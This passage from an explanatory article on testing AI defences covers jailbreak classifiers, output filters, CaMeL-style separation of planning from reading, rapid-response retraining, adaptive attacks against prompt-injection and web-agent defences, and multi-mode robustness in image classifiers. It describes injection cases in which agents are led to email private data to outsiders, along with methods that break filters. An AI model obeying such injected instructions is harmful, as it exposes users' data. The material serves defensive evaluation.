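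Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the request. This used 50% more compute, so the next version screened all traffic with a small filter and passed only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final version uses a linear probe on the protected model's activations as the first stage. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system blocks the exchange if a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger filter) is too high.

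The table compares the four designs. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Test queries | High-risk weaknesses | Computing cost relative to first row | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
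| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last design adds less than 1% to computing, while the first adds roughly 23.7% if its overhead matches what Sharma and colleagues reported. The refusal rate fell less than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the newer implementation of the old design already refused only 0.073%.

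The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk weakness, but no method that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to turn up about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The target questions and payments also changed between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

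### Checking the output with ordinary code

A filter can also be a few lines of ordinary software. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine configurations using more than 20,000 attacks. The test chatbot, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off, had three secret codes in its instructions. Another language model tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round. After each round, it reworked the most successful attacks and tried new approaches.

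Each secret in a reply added 0.3 to a leak score capped at 1, and a score of 0.9 or more counted as a critical leak.

| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input screening by fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Higher priority for the developer's instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
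| All of the above together | None in 500 (worst score 0.10) |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of the above together, including the output filter | None in 500 |

The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the secret instructions. It ran outside the model, so an argument that persuaded the model could not change the filter's decision. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included the filter. That figure may be for each configuration, because they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total. With the combined defences but no output filter, the model leaked fragments of the instructions in 23 of 5,000 attacks.

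Short tests were misleading. The defence that placed security rules before and after the user's text had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds, but this reached 0.95 in the longer run.

The test was unusually favourable to the output filter because the developers knew exactly which text to protect. Their scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact matches. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the reply could have passed the filter and the program would have recorded no leak. Rando and colleagues warned about this kind of overlap between a defence and the method used to evaluate it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss disguised leaks. Their company, Swept AI, sells this type of testing.

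For the email assistant, exact matching could protect a password or an access code, but not the contents of a private message, which the model can reword. A model cannot reveal a code it has never received, so the safest way to protect a code is to keep it out of the prompt and let separate software use it.

### Separating reading from acting

The assistant is vulnerable because the same model reads untrusted mail and decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides these jobs between two models. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Anna the agenda from Ben's last email:

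1. A planner, which sees the user's request and the available tools but no emails, writes a short program. The program fetches Ben's last email, has another model extract the agenda, and sends the result to Anna's address in the contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a reader, a language model that has no tools, and stores the agenda that the reader returns.
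3. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks this information against the company's security rules.

If the email contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, only the reader receives it. The reader may return a false agenda, but it can't add a forwarding step to the program.

Separating the models is not enough when an action depends on something in the email. If the user asks the assistant to send the agenda to an address that Ben mentions, an injected instruction could make the model that reads the email return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the agenda to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's third step deals with this kind of attack. A rule could block private mail to any address that came from an email, or require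 the user to confirm the address.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all of the test's injections. The company gives up some usefulness, but its protection no longer depends on the model recognising an attack.

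Several attacks remain possible:

- **False information.** The reader can still write a misleading summary. The user may then act on it, even though the assistant took no forbidden action.
- **Choices already in the plan.** If the plan says to delete an email when it is spam, an attacker may be able to make the reader call an important email spam.
- **Weak rules.** Somebody has to write the security rules, and CaMeL allows any harmful action that they permit.
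- **Several agents.** One protected agent may pass an attacker's text to another as if it were the user's request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the last problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without security rules. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. An instruction hidden in the database reached the third agent in the request it received, and that agent also emailed the data to an outsider. In a larger test, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. A version that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels reduced this to 0.0%, but completed fewer tasks.

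CaMeL also checks its rules only just before each action, so an agent can do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. This check can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain action, but it may reject some safe plans because it has to simplify loops.

Some requests don't fit the design. A planner that never reads emails cannot fully plan for "do what Anna asks in her last email", so the user would have to state the actions or approve them separately.

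Even without CaMeL, a company can greatly reduce the damage a fooled assistant could do. To guard against the three actions that the specification forbids, the company could remove the forwarding tool, let users recover deleted mail for 30 days, and require the user to approve each new outside address on a screen that the model doesn't control. But if there are too many approval requests, users may start approving them without reading them.

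### Repairing the system after release

Some attacks will get past these measures, so the operator needs a way to find them. The operator of the email assistant should log the user's request, the material the model read, the filter scores and every action the model took. Outside testers can also report weaknesses, especially if the operator pays them to.

Logs can also reveal an attacker who is still trying out attacks. Munirathinam's filter lowers its blocking threshold for a source that has sent a series of suspicious but permitted inputs. In one test, after ten such inputs, the filter blocked a later one that it would otherwise have allowed. The attacking model in the April 2026 study needed hundreds of attempts against most defences, which would give this kind of filter many chances to react, although an attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts.

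*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how quickly a filter can learn from a few observed jailbreaks. It tested six jailbreak strategies on three language models, all with the same input filter. In the most effective method, a language model took one successful example of each strategy and wrote about 1,000 variations aimed at other harmful requests. The filter was then fine-tuned on these variations and harmless requests.

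With one example per strategy, the update cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold, and that of variants the filter had not seen more than 15-fold. An attack that had worked 60% of the time would work less than 0.25% of the time in its original form and less than 4% of the time as a new variant. Without the generated examples, the average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12% after the update, compared with about 1.3% with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

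The second result may not hold for entirely new strategies, because the "new" attacks that Peng and colleagues tested on the updated filter were variations of known ones, such as a different code for disguising the request. They also assumed that the operator could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. An operator who could not do so would have no examples to learn from.

The value of a quick repair depends on how much harm occurs before it. In the earlier example, five attacks a day get past the filter. If the operator takes a week to find and fix the weakness, up to 35 attacks will have succeeded. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response most suitable when each failure does little harm or an attacker needs many exchanges to cause serious damage. It may be inadequate when a single reply can do great harm. If an email assistant sends private mail to an outsider, no later update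 can undo the damage, so restrictions on sending mail have to be in place before release.

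## Test the defence with attacks designed against it

A developer who adds a filter to the email assistant will probably test it on known prompt injections. The people who wrote those attacks had never seen the filter, so a good score shows only that it stops old attacks. An attacker who wants to get into mailboxes will study the filter and write new attacks. A fair test therefore needs adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against a particular defence after learning how it works.

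The attacker also has the easier job, because they need only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*).

### What an adaptive attack changes

An attack searches for inputs that score highly on some objective. If the objective ignores the defence, the search will produce inputs that the defence can catch. When a detector guards the road-sign classifier, for example, an altered picture has to fool both. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes one way to do this. The attacker picks an ordinary picture from another class, then alters a picture of a stop sign until its activations in an inner layer match the other picture's. This leaves little in those activations for a detector to flag.

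Even a perfect search can fail if its objective is badly chosen. Suppose an attacker gives each picture one score for fooling the classifier and another for fooling the detector, with any score above zero meaning success. If the attacker maximises the sum, a picture with scores of 10 and −1 beats one with scores of 2 and 2, although only the second gets past both programs. Maximising the lower of the two scores would pick the right picture. Tramèr and colleagues found that many developers had tested their defences with objectives that did not reliably measure success.

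The tester may also need a different search method, such as a query-based attack when the gradient is uninformative. The query budget may need to be larger too, because an attack that fails after 50 queries may succeed after 500.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

Many defences for image classifiers seemed to work because they left the attack without a useful gradient. Suppose a system rounds each colour value in a picture to one of eight levels, including 182 and 219, before classifying it. Suppose also that the classifier uses only two values, a and b, and answers "stop" if the score a − b − 10 is above zero. If a = 205 and b = 190, they are rounded to 219 and 182, so the score is 27.

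An engineer now runs PGD with a limit of 8. Changing a from 205 to 204 leaves the rounded value at 219, so the gradient is zero. That gives the attack no direction to move in, and the engineer records a success for the defence.

The attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if rounding did nothing. The gradient then shows that a should go down and b should go up. After three steps of 2, a is 199 and b is 196. Both round to 182, the score is −10 and the classifier no longer outputs "stop". The same change would have fooled the classifier without rounding, so the defence made the attack harder to find but did not make the classifier more robust.

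Athalye and colleagues call this trick backward pass differentiable approximation. It works on any step g that roughly preserves the picture (g(x) ≈ x), or that the attacker can imitate with a smooth function. The attacker keeps the real step when computing the classifier's output and replaces it only when computing the gradient. Using the imitation for both was useless against one defence they studied and many times less effective against another.

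They found two other ways defences hide gradients. One is to add randomness, which the attacker can overcome with the averaging described earlier. The other is to pass the picture through a network many times, which can make the gradient vanish or grow out of control. The attacker can get around this by searching only among pictures that the repeated processing would leave unchanged, so the gradient calculation can skip that processing.

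Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a hidden gradient. Three appeared earlier as signs of a weak attack: a one-step attack works better than one with many steps, an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, and an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures. The other two are that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points within the limit finds failures that the gradient attack misses, and that raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

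Any of these signs is a reason to distrust the test, but their absence does not show that the defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five checks as sufficient. Popovic and colleagues studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the checks do not catch every case of a hidden gradient.

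### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine could withstand a white-box attacker, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. The researchers' new attacks circumvented six of these seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits the developers had set.

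Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences. The seventh, designed for handwritten digits, kept an accuracy of 55%. These figures are for the defences alone, although some developers had also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not hide its gradient and kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8/255. A related training method kept 15% at half that limit.

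Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that came with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. For most, accuracy fell to that of an undefended or comparable baseline, which meant the defence added no robustness.

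Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, so the failures did not come from a lack of good attacks. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had made their attacks needlessly complicated. The successful attacks were all simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and often targeted just one or two components of a complex defence.

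Several of the thirteen defences were also combined with adversarial training. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, although their developers had presented them as stronger than either method by itself. As with one-step training, a network trained on weak attacks remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

This is strong evidence about how developers test defences, but it doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random. They did report every defence they selected. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues also allow that some versions of these techniques might improve robustness. They conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy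 would have defeated all thirteen defences.

### Twelve language-model defences

Developers of language-model defences mostly went back to weaker tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, observe that they usually run a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose search with a small budget. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences of four types:

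- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, repeating the user's request, and RPO, which searches for a protective text to add to the prompt.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret checks:** Data Sentinel, which tests whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a hidden code, and MELON, which runs an agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

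They used four families of attack, choosing for each defence those they expected to work best. One was a gradient-guided search over tokens, which they found unreliable and used only on RPO. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. This attacker had five tries per session and 32 sessions per target, and it could read the method section of the paper describing the defence. A third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attacks, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

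People wrote the fourth family of attacks. More than 500 entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on the AgentDojo test. They could watch the agent's actions and revise their attacks.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every tested case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Evolutionary search raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% under fixed attacks to 96%. Data Sentinel failed in every case, and the attacker could make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

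The table gives attack success rates for the seven other defences, which the team tested on up to 80 AgentDojo scenarios with several underlying models. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
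| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeated request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who used it to test a filter on this model would have measured a perfect score even if the filter did nothing. The evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the same undefended model.

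Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences give no more protection than an undefended model. That fits their results for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of this difference may be luck, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard also gave some protection, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

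Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. With Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

People and the evolutionary search both attacked 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The success rate per attempt was much lower. Against MELON it was between 0.0% and 2.4%, depending on the model, so a developer who reported only that rate would make the defence look far safer than it was.

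Nasr and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, to find out whether each defence could be broken rather than how much effort it would take. For the filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after every try, which an outsider might not see.

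They also left out CaMeL and similar systems, because in most of the scenarios an injected instruction could not have changed the agent's plan. Their results are therefore not evidence that CaMeL fails in the same way as the twelve.

### Attacks on layered defences

Combining several detectors in one filter may force an attacker to evade all of them at once. Munirathinam tested this on a small scale with his own open-source filter. An attacker who knew how its rewording detector worked cut detection from 19 of 20 attacks to none. In a separate test, attacks designed to evade the writing-style detector got past it every time, but the combined filter caught all 20.

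The second result is weak evidence of how the system would hold up against an attacker who targets all of it, because those attacks were built to evade only one of its parts. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Web agents facing hostile pages

A web agent uses websites on a person's behalf, so anyone who controls part of a page can try to misdirect it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied pop-ups that look like routine notices but lead to a page or file the attacker controls. They counted an attack as successful if the agent downloaded the file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm.

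The attacker knew how each defence worked, including its prompts and decision rules, but could not see its weights or gradients. For each page, a language model revised the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. The researchers tested two agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B, one that saw only screenshots and one that also received a list of the buttons and links on the page. They tested each defence three times on each of 180 pages.

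The adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average against both agents. The table shows the three defences that stopped a substantial share of the fixed attacks on at least one agent, and one that did not.

| Defence | Page-list agent, fixed | Page-list agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard (checks the screenshot) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
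| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD (adds worked examples to the prompt) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B (checks the page) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

The 92% average overstates the effect of adapting the attacks, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. The effect was clearest on SnapGuard. Nearly all its alarms had come from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity, which the attacker could alter by changing the page's appearance.

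Under this kind of access, DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task, held up best for the agent with the page list, and ICD, which uses worked examples, did best for the screenshot agent. Both defences worked mainly on attacks they were well suited to recognise. Attacks that asked for a permission succeeded only 43.3% of the time against DeAction. ICD's examples showed an agent refusing to enter a password, and false sign-in pages succeeded 46.7% of the time against it.

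DeAction's protection came with false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the page-list agent, compared with 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. Retraining WARD-2B on the attack pages stopped all the attacks, but it also raised the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. This comparison used the fixed attacks, so it doesn't show whether the retrained detector would stop new attacks adapted to it.

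Attackers may not need to query the agent they want to fool. Pages that Zhang and colleagues had successfully adapted to fool the Qwen agents also worked on agents based on two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. All three models are fairly small (8 to 30 billion parameters), and more capable agents might be harder to mislead.

### The objection that no defence could pass

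Adversarial training survived the 2018 re-evaluation, though at a reduced accuracy, and later attacks have not overturned it. This counts against critics of these tests, who object that an attacker with unlimited resources will defeat any defence, so a failure does not show how a defence would perform in ordinary use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) still calls adversarial training robust in practice, but adds that it scales poorly and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

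The attacks also needed only modest resources. When Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded against a defended agent, it typically took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and model. The email assistant's specification allows the attacker 1,000 practice runs on their own account, more than the search's maximum of 800. Zhang and colleagues allowed only ten rounds.

A single success rate does not show how much effort an attack took. If one defence fails immediately and another fails after a month of expert work, a test with a large enough budget gives them the same score. Security engineers have long measured the work needed to break a system, and testers can do the same for language models.

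### Success measured against computing cost

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plot the attack success rate against the computation the attack has used. They measure computation in arithmetic operations because one step of a gradient-guided search can require far more of them than one query with a ready-made prompt. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2·N·L operations, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations for 250 tokens. They then use each curve to find the computation at which the attack first reaches a 50% success rate.

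Which of two defences is better can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose defence A lets 20% of forbidden requests through on the first attempt and always blocks the rest, while defence B gives every attempt an independent 5% chance of success. After one attempt, the attacker's success rate is 20% against A and 5% against B. After ten, it is still 20% against A but 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, against B. B is better for up to four attempts, and A is better from the fifth.

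Ehghaghi and colleagues found such a crossing when they compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version trained further for safety. The attack used another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. With little computation, it succeeded more often against SafeRL, but with more computation it succeeded more often against the original. The ranking also depended on the type of attack:

| Attack | Operations to reach 50%, original | Operations to reach 50%, SafeRL | Success after ten steps, original | Success after ten steps, SafeRL |
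|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 21 trillion | 25 trillion | 86% | 83% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 31 trillion | 45 trillion | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient-guided search | Not reached | 189 trillion | 36% | 67% |

Safety training made the model more resistant to attacks in fluent language but more vulnerable to a gradient-guided search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because SafeRL's training used natural-language attacks, while the search finds unusual strings of tokens.

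Increasing the compute an attack needs deters an attacker only if the total is large compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Among three Qwen2.5 models, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters increased the compute needed for the gradient-guided search 20-fold but for the template attack only 2.8-fold, and an attacker can choose whichever method needs less. Even the gradient-guided search took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request.

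The computation figures are rough. They include the program that judges each reply, which by the paper's formula uses more computation than the target model. A real attacker could read the replies without such a program. The figures leave out the time people spend inventing attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks designed against a particular defence, and they stopped after ten steps, so stronger attackers might need less computation than the curves suggest.

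### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can use the following steps to assess a claim that a defence works. The examples refer to the email assistant.

1. **Write the claim in one sentence.** It should name the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, the failure and the highest acceptable rate. For example: "An outsider who knows the defences but not the weights, and who has 1,000 practice runs and ten emails per user, can cause a forbidden action for at most 1 in 1,000 users."
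2. **List the attacks.** At least one should target this defence, and its objective should cover the whole system. Each attack should also work on the undefended assistant, since otherwise its failure says nothing about the defence. For an image classifier, the reviewer should also go through the five signs of a hidden gradient.
3. **Check the budget.** The developers should report queries, computing and working hours, and plot the success rate against them. If the curve is still rising at the end, the test stopped too early.
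4. **Ask who attacked.** Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try. Outside testers should receive a full description of the defence and have a reason to succeed, such as a prize.
5. **Check the scoring.** The report should say whether the rate is per attempt or per user. Somebody should read the apparent successes, because automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring program. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase, which showed nothing about the defence. The report should also give the false alarm rate and the share of ordinary tasks completed.
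6. **Decide what would refute the claim.** The testers could take the best attack they found within the budget and run it against 3,000 test accounts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, they would expect about three failures, and ten or more would be very unlikely. Ten failures would therefore refute the claim, while none would support it only for that attack.

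## Check the defence against other kinds of attack

A defence that survives adaptive attacks has still been tested against only one kind of attack. The road-sign classifier's specification covers small pixel changes but not stickers or rotations, and a real attacker can use any of these. Engineers therefore need to know how well the defence protects against other kinds of attack.

### When the attacker can choose

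Suppose the classifier has a robust accuracy of 70% under small pixel changes and 60% under rotations. Out of 100 signs, pixel changes cause errors on 30 and rotations on 40. If the 40 signs include all 30, an attacker who can use either attack fools the classifier on 40 signs, so robust accuracy is 60%. If the two groups don't overlap, the attacker fools it on 70 signs, and robust accuracy is 30%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, robust accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

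Accuracy against an attacker who picks the more damaging mode for each picture is called union accuracy. For separate accuracies a and b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ union accuracy ≤ min(a, b)

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) describes the same two extremes for a pair of pixel limits. The range widens as modes are added, so with five modes at 90% each, the union accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Averaging the separate scores gives 65% in the example, which is higher than the union accuracy could be. To measure union accuracy, engineers have to run every attack on the same signs and count a sign as a failure if any attack succeeds.

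### Training against several modes

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one network can resist several kinds of attack at once. One kind was subject to an ℓ1 limit, which caps the total change (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ| ≤ ε). Unlike an ℓ∞ limit, it lets an attacker change a few numbers a lot.

They proved that the two can conflict, using the artificial task described earlier, in which a classifier can rely on one strong signal or on 10,000 weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong signal withstands small shifts to every number, but an attacker who can change the numbers by a total of 2 can turn that signal from +1 to −1 and fool it every time. That attack hardly affects a classifier that adds up the weak signals, because their sum is typically about 300, but shifting each signal by 0.06 reverses the sum.

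Tramèr and Boneh showed that, because of this conflict, any classifier's error rate on this task averages at least 50% over the two attacks. A program could match that 50% by always giving the same answer. They proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts, which can move the strong signal away from the position the classifier relies on. They caution that real data are much more complicated than this task.

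They then measured the conflict on CIFAR-10 in two experiments. In the first, the attacker could either change every value in a picture by up to 4/255, or change the values by a combined total of up to about eight of the picture's 3,072 values moving across their full range. In the second, the attacker could either make the same 4/255 change or rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The table gives union accuracies.

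| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attack | ℓ∞ attack or rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Against the other mode only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Against both, using all attacked versions | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Against both, using the worst version of each picture | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The network trained only against ℓ∞ changes had a robust accuracy of 71.0% in that mode, so anyone who tested only that mode would have missed nearly all of its weakness to rotations. Training on both modes recovered most of the loss, but the result was still about five percentage points below the best possible. Training on both also takes more computing, because the developer has to attack each picture in every mode.

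The failures overlapped heavily. The network with a union accuracy of 61.1% resisted either both modes or neither on most pictures. Its two separate accuracies averaged 64.1%, so its union accuracy would have been 28.2% if the failures had not overlapped.

Training on three pixel limits at once worked less well on handwritten digits, where union accuracy was only about 50%. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which blocks small changes spread across the image. An attacker can still push a few pixels past the threshold by changing them a lot. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so the gradient-based attacks used in training rarely found these changes, but attacks that don't use gradients did.

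Even union accuracy can overstate robustness, because an attacker may combine different kinds of attack. When Tramèr and Boneh split the attack's budget between a rotation and pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation this training needs or the conflict between modes. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) cites a theorem that, for many common networks, resistance to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes also gives some resistance to those in between, such as ℓ2. A developer might then need to train on only two modes. But the paper notes that fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained network against ℓ1 changes can undo some of its robustness. *RAMP* (2024), which trains against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together, notes that some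 alternatives to worst-case training are no more robust because they don't always use the strongest attack. All these methods assume that the developer knows the modes in advance.

### Attacks that the developer did not expect

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, each network against one of eight attacks. They then tested networks on attacks left out of their training, including artificial fog and snow, warping, and changes to a picture's JPEG compression. They scored each network's accuracy on an attack as a percentage of what networks trained against that attack could achieve. A score near 100 means that training a network without knowing the attack barely reduced its accuracy. The last column averages the scores for six such attacks.

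| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against ℓ2 | Score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, at the best limit tried | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, at the best limits tried | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

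Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the score on the other attacks. Beyond that, more robustness to ℓ∞ changes came with less robustness to everything else. An engineer who tested only ℓ∞ changes would not have noticed this loss. Training on both pixel limits took twice as much computing as ℓ2 training and added almost nothing. OpenAI (2019), summarising this line of work, warns that testing too narrow a range of attack sizes can also reverse the conclusions.

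A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and eight attacks, most of them new. The table gives plain accuracies for three versions of ResNet-50.

| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training, 8/255 | ℓ2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood-grain pattern | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
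| Shifted colour bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Coarser pixels | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the better baseline, but its whole advantage here comes from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, ℓ∞ training averages 10.4% and ℓ2 training averages 10.2%. Neither gives useful protection against coloured polygons, which cover parts of the picture somewhat as stickers do.

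A network can also do fairly well on these attacks without resisting small pixel changes. The large network ConvNeXt-V2, with no adversarial training, scored 0.0% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 but averaged 19.2% on the eight attacks, nearly twice the average of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Its size and extra training data probably explain much of this. Among networks of about the same size, an ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt averaged 22.3% and an ordinary one 9.7%, so adversarial training still helped.

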